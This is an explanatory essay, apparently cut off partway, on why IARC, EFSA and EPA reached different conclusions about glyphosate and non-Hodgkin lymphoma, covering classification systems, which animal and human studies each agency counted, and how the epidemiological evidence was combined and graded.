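# Why IARC, EFSA and EPA disagreed about glyphosate and cancer, and what the case warns of in AI risk assessment

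## What glyphosate is and what the three agencies concluded

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup and probably the most heavily used herbicide in the world. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, announced the opposite conclusion that November, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed with EFSA. All three reviewed largely the same research. The main human cancer in dispute is non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), a group of cancers of the lymphatic system.

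### The chemical and the products that contain it

Pure glyphosate is a colourless, odourless crystalline solid. It stops plants growing and kills them by blocking EPSPS, an enzyme they need to build several amino acids. According to EPA's *Revised Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2017), mammals do not have this enzyme. That is a fair reason to expect low toxicity in people, but it does not rule out cancer, because a chemical can harm animal cells in a different way from how it kills weeds.

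Chemists first made glyphosate in 1950 as a possible drug, and nobody discovered that it killed plants until 1970, according to the glyphosate chapter of IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017). It went on the US market in 1974. Because it kills crops as well as weeds, farmers at first sprayed it after harvest or between rows of trees and vines. In 1996, seed companies began to sell crops engineered to survive it, which let farmers spray whole fields while the crop was growing. According to EPA, US use rose from about 1.4 million pounds in 1974 to 40 million in 1995 and 280 to 290 million in 2014, nine-tenths of it on farms. World production had reached about 720,000 tonnes by 2012.

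EPA's scientists think most of this growth came from existing users spraying more, rather than from new users. So a farmer studied by cancer researchers in the 1980s probably handled much less glyphosate than the same farmer would have thirty years later.

People rarely spray pure glyphosate. Manufacturers convert it to a salt that dissolves easily, then add surfactants, soap-like ingredients that help the plant absorb it. The most notable surfactant is polyethoxylated tallow amine, or POEA. The product as sold is called a *formulation*. IARC cites a count of more than 750 glyphosate products in the United States. Glyphosate makes up 5 to 62 per cent of the common liquid concentrates.

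The farmers in the human studies handled formulations, which combine glyphosate with other ingredients. The rats and mice in the main feeding studies ate glyphosate alone, and laboratories looking for DNA damage have tested both. A finding from one kind of study therefore does not necessarily apply to another. IARC considered glyphosate and its formulations together, while EFSA and EPA limited their cancer conclusions to glyphosate itself. In its *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015), however, EFSA acknowledged that some published tests of formulations had found DNA damage, and it asked for further work on them.

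### Who did the assessing

IARC's *Monographs* programme assesses whether an agent can cause cancer. IARC does not regulate, and leaves governments to decide how to respond. For each volume, it assembles a new working group of outside scientists. The programme's rule book, the Preamble of IARC (2006), requires members to have expertise and no real or apparent conflicts of interest. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of an employer or a government. They prepare drafts beforehand, meet for about a week, split into subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms, and settle the evaluation in a plenary session. They may use only publicly available evidence.

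The glyphosate group, 17 experts from 11 countries, met in Lyon from 3 to 10 March 2015 and assessed four other pesticides in the same week. *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate* (Guyton, Loomis, Grosse and colleagues, 2015) reported the result ten days later. It lists an observer for Monsanto and a representative of EPA, Jess Rowland, among the attendees. Observers and representatives have no say in the evaluation. Six months later Rowland chaired the EPA committee that reached the opposite conclusion.

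EFSA assessed glyphosate as part of a legal procedure that was already under way, the periodic renewal that EU pesticide approvals require. Companies seeking renewal must supply a dossier of studies. One member state then drafts an assessment, which EFSA and experts from the other states review. For glyphosate, the applicants were a task force of 24 companies. Germany drafted the assessment, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on human health. EFSA received the draft in December 2013.

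The European experts first discussed glyphosate in February 2015, a month before IARC's Lyon meeting, and a large majority already thought it highly unlikely to cause cancer. In April the European Commission asked EFSA to take account of IARC's findings. Germany wrote an addendum on the IARC monograph, and the experts reconsidered the question by teleconference in September. All but one still thought glyphosate unlikely to be a cancer hazard, though most had formed that view before IARC met.

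EPA's Office of Pesticide Programs, which must review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, assessed glyphosate. EPA's *Evaluation of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate* (2015) recounts the agency's earlier changes of position. In 1985 EPA called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen because of kidney tumours in male mice. A scientific advisory panel found those tumours equivocal in 1986 and recommended "not classifiable". In 1991, after two new rat studies, EPA moved glyphosate to the most reassuring category it then had, "Evidence of Non-Carcinogenicity for Humans".

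IARC's announcement helped prompt another review at EPA. The agency's internal Cancer Assessment Review Committee met in September 2015 and signed its report on 1 October, a few weeks before EFSA published. The report became public the following May, when EPA put it online and then took it down, as Farm Progress reported in *Glyphosate not likely to cause cancer to humans, EPA says*. EPA sent a longer assessment, its *Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2016), to an outside scientific panel in December 2016 and revised it a year later in response to the panel's report. EPA (2019) cited the revised paper for its reasoning and restated the conclusion in the words given in the last row below.

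| Date | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | IARC working group | "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A) |
| October 2015 | EPA's internal committee | "Not Likely to be Carcinogenic to Humans" |
| November 2015 | EFSA | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans"; no classification as a carcinogen |
| September 2016 | EPA issue paper | "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", with the verdict confined to doses that matter for judging risks to people |
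| December 2017 | EPA revised paper | "not likely to be carcinogenic" |

Nestle (2016), a writer on food policy, quoted the 2016 sentence and emphasized its condition about doses, which is easy to overlook. EFSA attached no such condition and used the word "hazard".

### Hazard, risk and the terms of the evidence

A *hazard* is an agent's capacity to cause harm under some conditions of exposure. *Risk* is the likelihood and size of the harm at the exposures people have. Asbestos sealed inside a wall is a hazard that poses little risk until somebody drills into it. IARC evaluates hazards even where present risks are very low, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise those risks.

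Evidence about a cancer hazard comes from three kinds of study. Human studies might compare lymphoma rates among farmers who do and don't spray glyphosate. Animal studies look for tumours, for instance in mice fed glyphosate for two years. Mechanistic studies examine how an agent could cause cancer, for example by testing whether it breaks DNA in cultured human cells. Damage to DNA or chromosomes is called *genotoxicity*.

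The human studies report their results mainly as a *relative risk*, the rate of disease in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people. If 30 in 100,000 sprayers develop NHL in a year and 20 in 100,000 non-sprayers do, the relative risk is 1.5. A value of 1 means no difference. Researchers who start with patients and compare them with healthy people calculate an *odds ratio*, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare.

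Any such figure is an estimate, so it comes with a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. (The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies.) IARC's working group combined the NHL studies and got 1.3, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.65, which barely excludes 1. One analysis of Swedish patients gave a higher estimate, 1.85, but its interval ran from 0.55 to 6.20. EPA's committee cites both results. The Swedish result is compatible with both a sixfold increase and a protective effect, so it is nearly uninformative on its own.

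A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the exposure had no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 mice eat glyphosate, and five mice develop a rare tumour, all of them among the 50 that ate it. If glyphosate had no effect, all five tumours would occur in that group about three times in 100, so p is about 0.03. By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

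### "Limited" and "sufficient"

IARC's working groups grade the human and animal evidence separately, and most of the glyphosate dispute is about two of the grades. IARC's Preamble defines the words used for these grades more narrowly than everyday usage does.

For human studies, *sufficient* evidence means that the group considers a causal relationship established because studies have found a positive relationship between exposure and cancer, and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. *Limited* evidence means that studies have found a positive association and the group finds a causal interpretation credible, but "chance, bias or confounding could not be ruled out with reasonable confidence". Bias is a systematic error in a study, as when people with cancer try harder than healthy people to recall past pesticide use. Confounding is the effect of another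 cause that accompanies the exposure. For example, a farmer who sprays glyphosate usually sprays other chemicals too.

For animal studies, *sufficient* evidence again means a causal relationship, here between the agent and an increase in malignant tumours, or in a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones. The increase must usually appear in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. An increase in both sexes in one well-conducted study can also be enough. Occasionally, a single study in one sex is enough if the tumours are unusual enough in number, site, type or age at onset. *Limited* evidence suggests an effect but is not conclusive. For example, the increase may come from only one experiment or involve only benign tumours, or there may be unresolved questions about the studies' design, conduct or interpretation.

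IARC's working group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) in humans and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals. It also found strong mechanistic evidence of genotoxicity and oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage inside cells.

EU law adopted these definitions almost word for word. CNRS's *Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants* (2025), a summary of the rules by the French national research centre, attributes the definitions to IARC and adds that an EU classification reflects a substance's intrinsic properties and doesn't indicate the level of risk. EFSA's experts and IARC's were therefore using essentially the same definitions, but they disagreed about whether the glyphosate studies met them.

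### Three sets of categories

Each system has its own rules for assigning a category based on the graded evidence. The table compares the categories, but its rows match only roughly.

| IARC (2006 criteria) | EU | EPA (2005 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic to humans | 1A: known human carcinogen, largely on human evidence | Carcinogenic to Humans |
| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | 1B: presumed human carcinogen, largely on animal evidence | Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans |
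| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | 2: suspected human carcinogen | Suggestive Evidence of Carcinogenic Potential |
| Group 3: not classifiable | no category | Inadequate Information to Assess Carcinogenic Potential |
| Group 4: probably not carcinogenic | no category | Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans |

IARC put glyphosate in the second row and EPA put it in the fifth, a wide gap for two bodies reading much the same literature. EFSA's result has no row because the EU leaves a substance unclassified if it doesn't meet the criteria, whether the evidence is reassuring or insufficient.

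IARC uses "probably" to indicate a higher level of evidence than "possibly", but gives the word no quantitative meaning, and EPA's guidelines treat "likely" the same way. Neither word describes how strong a carcinogen is, so Group 2A does not mean that glyphosate will probably give its users cancer.

EPA's middle descriptor, "suggestive evidence", can apply to as little as one positive cancer result in a large database that also contains negative studies in other species. EPA's scientists considered it for glyphosate in 2016. They acknowledged that some findings might support it if viewed in isolation, but rejected it after weighing all the data.

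### Where the disagreement could have come from

The day after EFSA published, Nature News' *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) offered three explanations for why IARC and EFSA disagreed. IARC had assessed products as well as the chemical, the two bodies approached risk differently, and they had looked at different studies. All three are plausible, but they leave out several points at which assessors with the same evidence could still disagree.

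The assessments could first diverge in which studies the agencies selected. EFSA's reviewers, for instance, used five mouse studies, of which IARC had assessed two. The agencies may also have interpreted each type of evidence differently. One group may trust a rising trend across doses, while another wants a clear difference between dosed and undosed animals. Their rules for combining the evidence could differ too, so two agencies that graded every type of evidence identically could still reach different categories. Or the agencies may have been answering different questions, such as whether they were assessing hazard or risk, and whether they were assessing the pure chemical or the mixture that is sprayed.

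The last possible explanation for the disagreement is outside influence, and both sides raised it, or something close to it, within the year. Monsanto said it was "outraged" by IARC's report. Greenpeace later called EFSA's report a "whitewash" and objected to its use of unpublished industry studies.

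## Which studies each agency was willing to count

IARC, EFSA and EPA all relied on studies that manufacturers had paid for to learn nearly everything they knew about tumours in animals given glyphosate, although people often describe the dispute as independent science against company science. Researchers had published only one two-year study of glyphosate alone in rats, and none in mice.

Academics had also published two studies of glyphosate products, and both reported extra tumours. IARC rejected them as inadequate. In one, the researchers painted a product on the skin of 20 mice per group for 32 weeks and never examined the growths under a microscope. The other used ten rats of each sex per group, compared with about 50 in a normal cancer study. That left the company studies, and the agencies differed over how many to accept and in what form.

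### Public data or full reports

When IARC's working groups judge whether an agent causes cancer, they may use only evidence that anyone can read. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2006), a study of people, animals or mechanisms counts if a journal has published or accepted it, or if a government agency has put the data in a public report. In exceptional cases, a finished doctoral thesis also counts. Groups may consult unpublished material on an agent's production and use. They must also judge whether each study is reported in enough detail. For an animal study, the group considers, among other things, whether the doses and duration were suitable, whether dosed animals survived as long as undosed ones, how many animals a pathologist examined, and whether the researchers analysed the results properly.

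A confidential company study can therefore reach IARC only second-hand. The working group knew most of the glyphosate feeding studies through EPA memoranda from 1985 to 1991, or through a 2006 report by the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an international expert panel. This probably skews the evidence IARC can count toward disputed findings, because regulators write most about the results they argue over and less about studies that found no effect. EPA, for example, left a long public record on the mouse study whose kidney tumours it had debated in the 1980s.

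IARC's director defended the rule in a briefing note to the agency's governing bodies. According to IARC (2018), the programme accepts industry studies that appear in journals, or that regulators release, if they are detailed enough for independent review. The purpose is to let others examine the basis of a decision "rather than relying on appeals to authority or trust".

EFSA and EPA work from the companies' full reports, most of them *guideline studies*, tests run to an official protocol and submitted to regulators. A full report includes results for individual animals, and reviewers can use it to check whether a tumour occurred in an animal that died early or whether the feed contained the intended dose. Reviewers who have every report can also check whether a tumour that became more common in one study did so in the others, which is hard with only two studies.

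The drawback is that outsiders cannot repeat the assessment. Critics of Germany's draft assessment for the EU complained that the public version listed no authors and had most of its references blacked out, including those to ordinary journal articles.

Both sides are right about what the other gives up. Completeness helps most with the question of chance, since one odd result means less among ten studies than among two, while outside checking helps most when the verdict depends on judgement, as the glyphosate verdict did. Regulators and companies can provide more of both by releasing more data. In *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* (2020), Christopher Portier, a critic of EFSA who had attended the Lyon meeting as an invited specialist, found 21 long-term animal studies in regulators' documents and reviews, 13 of them good and detailed enough to reanalyse.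 He could not have done this with the material IARC had in 2015.

### Counting the animal studies

There were so many studies because manufacturers had repeated one another's work. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, explained that companies had no effective legal way to share animal data and also had to show that glyphosate from different manufacturing processes was safe. Sometimes a change in the official protocol forced a repeat. Their review covered 14 long-term studies, and the table shows what happened to them.

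| | Greim and colleagues reviewed | IARC evaluated | IARC described but did not evaluate | EU reviewers accepted, of those IARC did not evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rats | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The EU's reviewers had five valid studies that IARC had not evaluated, two in mice and three in rats. They set aside a third such mouse study, from 2001, because they suspected a viral infection among the animals. They also rejected a fourth rat study for its deficiencies. It was probably one from 1997 for which, according to Greim and colleagues, the laboratory had not characterised the test substance.

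IARC's defenders also counted five extra studies, but with three in mice and two in rats. Their mouse count differs because they included the study with the suspected infection. This doesn't explain the difference of one rat study. Whichever rat count is right, the extra rat evidence was reassuring, because in IARC's own summaries none of the four studies had a statistically significant increase in tumours.

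### The review that IARC declined to use

Greim and colleagues' review appeared on 26 February 2015, five days before the Lyon meeting opened, and IARC received a copy before the meeting. Monsanto had commissioned the review and employed one of its four authors. The full study reports remained confidential, but Greim and colleagues had obtained access to them and put the tumour counts from all 14 studies in an online supplement. This made public the numbers that the public-data rule had excluded.

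The IARC working group described the seven unfamiliar studies in its monograph but evaluated none of them. It gave nearly the same reason each time, that the article and supplement contained too little experimental data. Its examples of missing information were statistical methods, the choice of doses, weight gain, survival, details of the microscopic examination and the stability of glyphosate in the feed.

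The IARC working group largely followed its rules. Under the *Preamble*, a group is supposed to look for several of the items that were missing. It may also set a study aside if it prints its reasons in square brackets, which this group did.

But the rules did not require the refusal. A working group may run its own analyses of published data, and this one had already done so with tumour counts from JMPR's report. Testing whether tumours become more frequent as the dose rises requires little more than the doses, the group sizes and the number of animals with tumours, all of which Greim and colleagues had supplied.

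The group was also less strict with a lifetime rat study from EPA's files. It evaluated the study and noted an increase in benign pancreatic tumours, although it had no information on the animals' body weight or survival. Greim and colleagues gave more information than that for some of the studies the group excluded. Their tables for several rat studies separate the animals that died early from those killed at the end, so a reader can work out survival. In a 1997 study, for instance, 29 of 50 males on the top dose lived to the end, against 18 of 50 undosed males.

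One of IARC's critics later found that the review even contained a figure the working group had reported as missing. It was the number of kidney tumours in female mice in the study EPA had argued over in the 1980s, and it was zero in every group.

The working group could reasonably answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that EPA's staff had read the full report of the lifetime rat study, whereas the review was written by people with a stake in the answer. However, the reason it gave in print for its refusal was missing detail. The rules allowed either decision. EPA's internal committee, which met six months later, listed at least two of the extra rat studies as cited in Greim and colleagues' review.

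The episode became public in October 2017, when Reuters compared a draft of the monograph with the final text and reported that somebody had removed findings that glyphosate did not cause cancer. The Scientist's *WHO Cherry-Picked Data on Pesticide, Investigation Finds* relayed the story and IARC's denial. According to IARC (2017), most of the differences concerned this one review. The draft had repeated the review's conclusions, and the working group removed them after deciding that it could not evaluate them independently.

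That account fits the published monograph, which still describes the studies. But nobody outside the meeting can confirm it from the record, because IARC does not publish drafts or attribute changes to individuals. IARC argues that confidentiality protects working group members from pressure and points out that Monsanto's observer had access to all the drafts. Even so, outsiders can check IARC's evidence much more easily than its deliberations. Reuters had the draft only because Monsanto had obtained it in litigation.

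### The unpublished results on farmers

Reuters had made a more serious accusation that June, about human evidence. The Agricultural Health Study (AHS), a long-running US study, follows about 89,000 people, all licensed pesticide applicators or their spouses. IARC's working group considered its early published results, which showed no link between glyphosate and NHL. By 2013 the study's researchers had drafted an update, which, according to The Epidemiology Monitor, had more cases and longer follow-up. Aaron Blair, an epidemiologist at the US National Cancer Institute, worked on the drafts and chaired IARC's working group in Lyon in March 2015.

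Blair did not tell the group about the update, according to the Reuters report, which Food Quality & Safety republished. In a sworn deposition in March 2017, Monsanto's lawyers asked him whether the unpublished data showed "no evidence of an association" between glyphosate and NHL. He replied, "Correct," according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Missing data could have cleared glyphosate of cancer link*. He also accepted that IARC's analysis would have been different with the new data.

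Reuters showed the drafts to outside statisticians. One of them, David Spiegelhalter, told Reuters that the study had been strong enough to detect links with other pesticides, so it should have detected a link with glyphosate too, Food Quality & Safety reported. His argument holds only if a glyphosate link would be about as strong as the others. IARC's combined estimate for glyphosate was a relative risk of 1.3, and a study can easily miss an effect of that size while finding larger ones.

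The National Cancer Institute told Reuters that the results had not come out because there was too much material to evaluate every major group of pesticides in one paper. The researchers had therefore kept the herbicides for later, according to Food Quality & Safety.

IARC (2017) replied within two days that its secretariat had not known about the results and that the working group had considered no unpublished results from the AHS or any other study. The director's note of January 2018 added that Blair had also answered "No" in the deposition when asked whether anything Monsanto's lawyers had produced had changed the opinions he held at the meeting.

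The two answers are compatible. A large study with no sign of an effect would have lowered IARC's combined estimate for NHL, whose confidence interval barely excluded 1. Blair agreed that this would have changed the analysis. But a scientist could still find a causal link credible based on the other studies, and "limited" evidence requires only a positive association and a credible causal link.

U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group and persistent critic of the pesticide industry, said in *Monsanto Spin Doctors Target Cancer Scientist In Flawed Reuters Story* that Reuters also left things out. It noted that the deposition and a draft mentioned concerns about "relatively small" subgroups of exposed cases. Blair had also testified about a second dataset, the North American Pooled Project, whose glyphosate results were less favourable to Monsanto. Gillam (2017), writing for the same group, updated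 her rebuttal in 2019 to report that Monsanto had given the Reuters journalist the documents, along with talking points.

The pooled project seems to me the best argument for IARC's rule.

If the group had accepted Blair's draft, it could hardly have refused other unfinished work, and its evidence would have depended on which unpublished results its members happened to know about.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat thought the rule a poor excuse. In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* (2019), he pointed out that the AHS's methods were widely known, that a 2014 paper had described the statistical methods behind the NHL analysis, and that at least one member of the group knew the results existed. He argued that if the aim was a valid assessment, IARC owed a fuller explanation for going ahead without those results. Kabat has a point, since the rule barred the group from using unpublished results but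 not from mentioning that they existed or waiting for them. But the wait would have been long, as the new analysis came out 30 months after the meeting.

Blair's silence doesn't explain why EFSA disagreed with IARC, because EFSA's reviewers used the same published human studies, without the update.

### Good Laboratory Practice as a filter

Regulators also screened studies, and their criteria mainly disadvantaged academic papers. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work, so that an inspector can trace a reported result back to the raw data. Official test guidelines specify which species and how many animals to use, how to choose the doses and what to measure.

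Greim and colleagues graded the reliability of their 14 studies on a common scale, the Klimisch score. A study that complies with GLP and a suitable guideline gets a 1, "fully reliable". A study that departs from the guideline in harmless ways gets a 2, and one with serious flaws or an unsuitable design gets a 3. A report with too little information to judge gets a 4. The lifetime rat study in which IARC noted pancreatic tumours got a 3, because the laboratory had not worked under GLP and the top dose was well below what the animals could tolerate.

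University laboratories seldom work under GLP, and often no guideline exists for the questions they ask, so their papers start at a disadvantage on such a scale. This is partly why Germany's reviewers gave less weight to many published tests for DNA damage. In a reply to criticism from Portier, EFSA (2017) called agreed procedures and guidelines "essential for ensuring consistency" in regulatory assessments. This defence has some merit, because studies with the same design are easier to compare and a reviewer with fixed criteria has less room to favour convenient results.

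IARC's defenders objected that GLP compliance does not guarantee a valid design, sound statistics or proper attention to bias. Greim and colleagues themselves gave a GLP-compliant one-year dog study a score of 2, because even its highest dose was too low to meet the guideline's aim. It would make more sense to treat GLP compliance as evidence that the reported numbers are genuine, and to judge the design separately.

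### How much the choice of studies explains

The extra animal studies let the EU's reviewers compare tumour rates at similar doses across four usable studies in one strain of mouse, CD-1. When a tumour became more common in one study but not in the others, they took this as a sign that the increase was due to chance. IARC had only two such studies, which gave it little basis for comparison.

The full set of studies may well not have changed IARC's conclusion, though. Two of the three mouse studies it declined to evaluate had significant increases in lymphoma, according to its own monograph. A working group looking for reasons to condemn glyphosate would have wanted to include those studies. The EU's reviewers had the full reports, saw the lymphoma increase in the study they accepted, and discounted it.

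Selection explains even less of the disagreement over the human evidence, because IARC and EFSA had the same studies but trusted them to different degrees. Germany's reviewers labelled all the case-control studies, which compare patients with healthy people, "not reliable". IARC based its finding of limited evidence mainly on those studies. EPA later sorted the human studies into quality groups, including "moderate" and "low".

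## Studies of farmers and pesticide applicators

In 2015 the human evidence on glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) came mainly from six studies. Five were case-control studies, most of which pointed to a higher risk among people who had used glyphosate. The sixth, a cohort study called the Agricultural Health Study (AHS), had found almost no difference in risk between users and non-users.

### How the two designs go wrong

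In a case-control study, researchers ask people who have NHL (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls) which pesticides they have used. If a larger share of the cases than the controls used glyphosate, the odds ratio is above 1. This method works well for a rare cancer because researchers can find hundreds of patients through hospitals and cancer registries. Three US studies from the Midwest had 870 cases between them. The AHS followed more than 54,000 pesticide applicators for a median of 6.7 years and found 92 cases.

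The design works badly when exposure is rare. The Midwestern researchers enrolled patients between 1979 and 1986, when few farmers sprayed glyphosate. Only 5.5 per cent of their participants had used it, according to Zhang, Rana and colleagues in *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2019). The final analysis had 650 cases, of whom only 36 had used glyphosate, and the older Swedish analysis had eight such cases.

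A bigger worry is recall bias, because patients may try harder than healthy people to remember past exposures. Suppose 100 patients and 100 healthy people each include 20 glyphosate users, so there is no link. If all 20 patients remember using it but five of the healthy users forget, the odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (15/85), or about 1.4, which is higher than the 1.3 IARC got by combining the real studies.

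Recall bias can be worse when relatives answer for patients who have died. IARC describes a Nebraska study of brain tumours in which the odds ratio for glyphosate was 0.4 among people who answered for themselves and 3.1 where a relative answered. In the Midwestern lymphoma studies, relatives answered for 31 per cent of the cases and 40 per cent of the controls. There is a little evidence, though, that cases and controls recalled their pesticide use about equally well. In Kansas, researchers checked 110 people's answers with the firms that sold them pesticides. The firms usually reported fewer purchases than the buyers did, but the discrepancy did not consistently differ between cases and controls.

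Differences in who agrees to take part can also bias the results. In the Canadian study, 67 per cent of the patients but only 48 per cent of the controls took part. If farmers who sprayed a lot were less willing than other healthy people to fill in a long questionnaire, the controls would include too few users, and the odds ratio would be too high.

The AHS is a cohort study, so it recorded exposure before disease. Between 1993 and 1997, its researchers asked licensed applicators in Iowa and North Carolina about their pesticide use, then followed state cancer registries to see who developed cancer. The applicators answered before they knew whether they would get lymphoma, so the disease could not influence their answers.

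Participants' answers could still be wrong. The researchers asked 4,088 of them similar questions twice, a year apart. Their answers matched 82 per cent of the time on whether they had ever used glyphosate, but only 52 per cent of the time on how many days a year they used it.

Random errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. In the earlier example, the relative risk was 1.5, with 30 cases a year per 100,000 sprayers and 20 per 100,000 other people. If a fifth of the people in each group really belong in the other, the apparent rates become 28 and 22, and the apparent relative risk falls to 1.27. Case-control studies have this problem too, in addition to any recall bias.

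IARC's defenders argued that the cohort's 6.7 years of follow-up were too short for a cancer that may take much longer to appear. EPA replied that participants had reported their glyphosate use from before they enrolled, so their exposure went back further than the follow-up did. This only partly answers the objection, because US farmers used far less glyphosate before the mid-1990s than after.

Finally, studies can lose participants. The AHS's researchers had lost track of only 298 people by 2001, but they had to leave about 36 per cent of the applicators out of their most detailed analyses because of incomplete questionnaires.

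### The six studies

The table gives the most fully adjusted result for people who had ever used glyphosate, compared with people who had not.

| Study | Cases who had used glyphosate | Estimate (95% interval) | Adjusted for other pesticides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Midwest, three studies pooled, 1979–86 | 36 | 2.1 (1.1–4.0) or 1.6 (0.9–2.8) | Yes |
| Canada, 1991–94 | 51 | 1.20 (0.83–1.74) | No |
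| Sweden, two studies pooled, 1987–92 | 8 | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) | Yes |
| Sweden, 1999–2002 | 29 | 1.51 (0.77–2.94) | Yes |
| France, 2000–04 | 12 | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) | No |
| AHS, 1993–2001 | not reported (92 cases in all) | 1.1 (0.7–1.9) | Yes |

The Midwestern study gives two estimates, from two ways of analysing the data. It tried to separate the effects of 47 pesticides at once, which is hard with 36 exposed cases. Ordinary logistic regression gave 2.1. Hierarchical regression, which starts from an expectation about each pesticide, based partly on its chemical class and earlier evidence, and pulls unstable estimates towards it, gave 1.6, and the interval then included 1. The epidemiologist Anneclaire De Roos was the first author of both this study and the 2005 AHS analysis, so the evidence wasn't split between rival research teams.

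IARC's working group described these results a little too strongly. It wrote in its summary that the US and Canadian studies and two Swedish ones had reported statistically significant increases in NHL. The Swedish increases were significant only before the researchers adjusted for other pesticides. The Canadian increase was significant only among men who used glyphosate on more than two days a year.

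Adjusting for other pesticides matters because some of those that glyphosate users also spray may cause NHL. Adjustment reduced the estimate from 2.02 to 1.51 in the newer Swedish study and from 3.04 to 1.85 in the older Swedish data. EPA was not quite right when it wrote that adjustment always brought the estimate closer to 1. For the Midwestern data, Zhang and colleagues calculated an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.80, and adjustment by ordinary regression raised it to 2.1, though the adjusted analysis also left out people with missing answers.

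None of the researchers adjusted for diesel fumes, solvents, sunlight or contact with farm animals, which EPA lists as other possible causes of NHL in farmers. Farmers had more NHL than other people before glyphosate existed, so something else on farms probably contributes to it. The lack of adjustment is a serious problem for studies that compare farmers with townspeople, but less serious in the AHS, where most participants farmed and nearly all worked with pesticides.

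### How 1.5 became 1.3

No single study had enough exposed cases to settle the question, so researchers combined the studies in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their results. They take the logarithm of each relative risk and weight it by one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision. A narrower interval means a smaller standard error and so a larger weight. The Canadian study's 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 1.74, and the logarithms of those limits are 0.74 apart. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error is 0.19 and the weight is about 28. The older Swedish analysis gets a weight of less than 3.

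Leah Schinasi and Maria Leon published the first such estimate in 2014. They combined all six studies and got 1.5, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.0. But they had not used the most fully adjusted results for the two Swedish entries. IARC's working group replaced those two figures and got 1.3 (1.03 to 1.65) from the same six studies.

The correction also made the studies' results more consistent. I², the share of the variation between results that is more than chance would produce, fell from about 33 per cent in Schinasi and Leon's analysis to zero in IARC's.

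A less conspicuous choice was which estimate to use from the Midwestern study. The working group's result matches what the formula gives with the larger one, 2.1. EPA's scientists used the smaller one, 1.6, in their own combined analysis and got a lower limit of 1.01, compared with the working group's 1.03. Ellen Chang and Elizabeth Delzell tried several versions of the analysis in 2016, and their estimates ranged only from 1.3 to 1.4, with lower limits of about 1.0.

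The agencies agreed on the arithmetic. Everyone who used the adjusted results got a relative risk of about 1.3, and nobody could say with much confidence that it differed from 1. A meta-analysis can reduce random error, but if recall bias inflates the results of four of the six studies, it also inflates the average of all six.

### Limited, very limited or undecided

IARC's working group called this "limited evidence". It treated the AHS, the Midwestern study and the Canadian study as key because they were large. It gave weight to the fact that the excess in the case-control studies persisted after adjustment for other pesticides, and acknowledged that the AHS showed no excess.

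EFSA's experts called the evidence "very limited", a grade that is in neither IARC's definitions nor the EU's. In practice, it meant too little evidence to count towards classification. Most of them thought the studies had low statistical power and inconsistent results, and they gave the cohort more weight than the case-control studies. Germany's reviewers similarly said that they had seen no consistent positive association and that "the most powerful study showed no effect".

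These reasons are weaker than they sound. The results look consistent if a reader compares their estimates and intervals, as I² does, rather than counting how many are statistically significant. The AHS's interval ran from 0.7 to 1.9, so it was compatible both with no effect and with the estimate of 1.3 from all six studies combined. Despite its size, the AHS was less precise than the Canadian study, which had a narrower interval and got almost twice as much weight in IARC's average.

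Germany's reviewers justified the label "not reliable" partly by saying that the case-control studies lacked information on glyphosate exposure, smoking or earlier illnesses. IARC's defenders replied that most of the papers contained this information. EPA's scientists also disagreed with the German reviewers. They rated the newer Swedish study "high" quality, the same as the AHS, and the other four case-control studies "moderate". They rated a six-country European study "low", but it had only four exposed cases and two exposed controls.

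EPA was more hesitant about non-Hodgkin lymphoma than about glyphosate and cancer overall. In 2017 its scientists wrote that they could not "exclude chance and/or bias" as an explanation for the association, and that the data did not allow a conclusion either way. Their first point is close to IARC's definition of limited evidence. IARC's group also judged a causal link credible, and the definition gives no test for credibility.

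"Limited" was a fair description of the evidence from studies available in March 2015. The estimates were consistent, the combined figure was slightly above 1, and the grade requires only a credible association. EFSA's experts had good reasons to doubt that glyphosate caused the excess, but the grade already allows for such doubt.

### Longer follow-up and larger pools

The strongest new evidence is the AHS update that was unpublished when IARC met. Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues published it in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 2018. They followed 54,251 applicators for a median of about 17.5 years and recorded 575 cases of NHL, six times as many as in the 2005 analysis. They divided glyphosate users into quarters by lifetime exposure, based on days of use and the likely intensity of exposure on those days. The relative risks compared with applicators who had never used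 glyphosate were 0.83, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.87 from the lowest quarter to the highest, with no trend. The confidence interval for the highest quarter was 0.64 to 1.20, which excludes IARC's 1.3.

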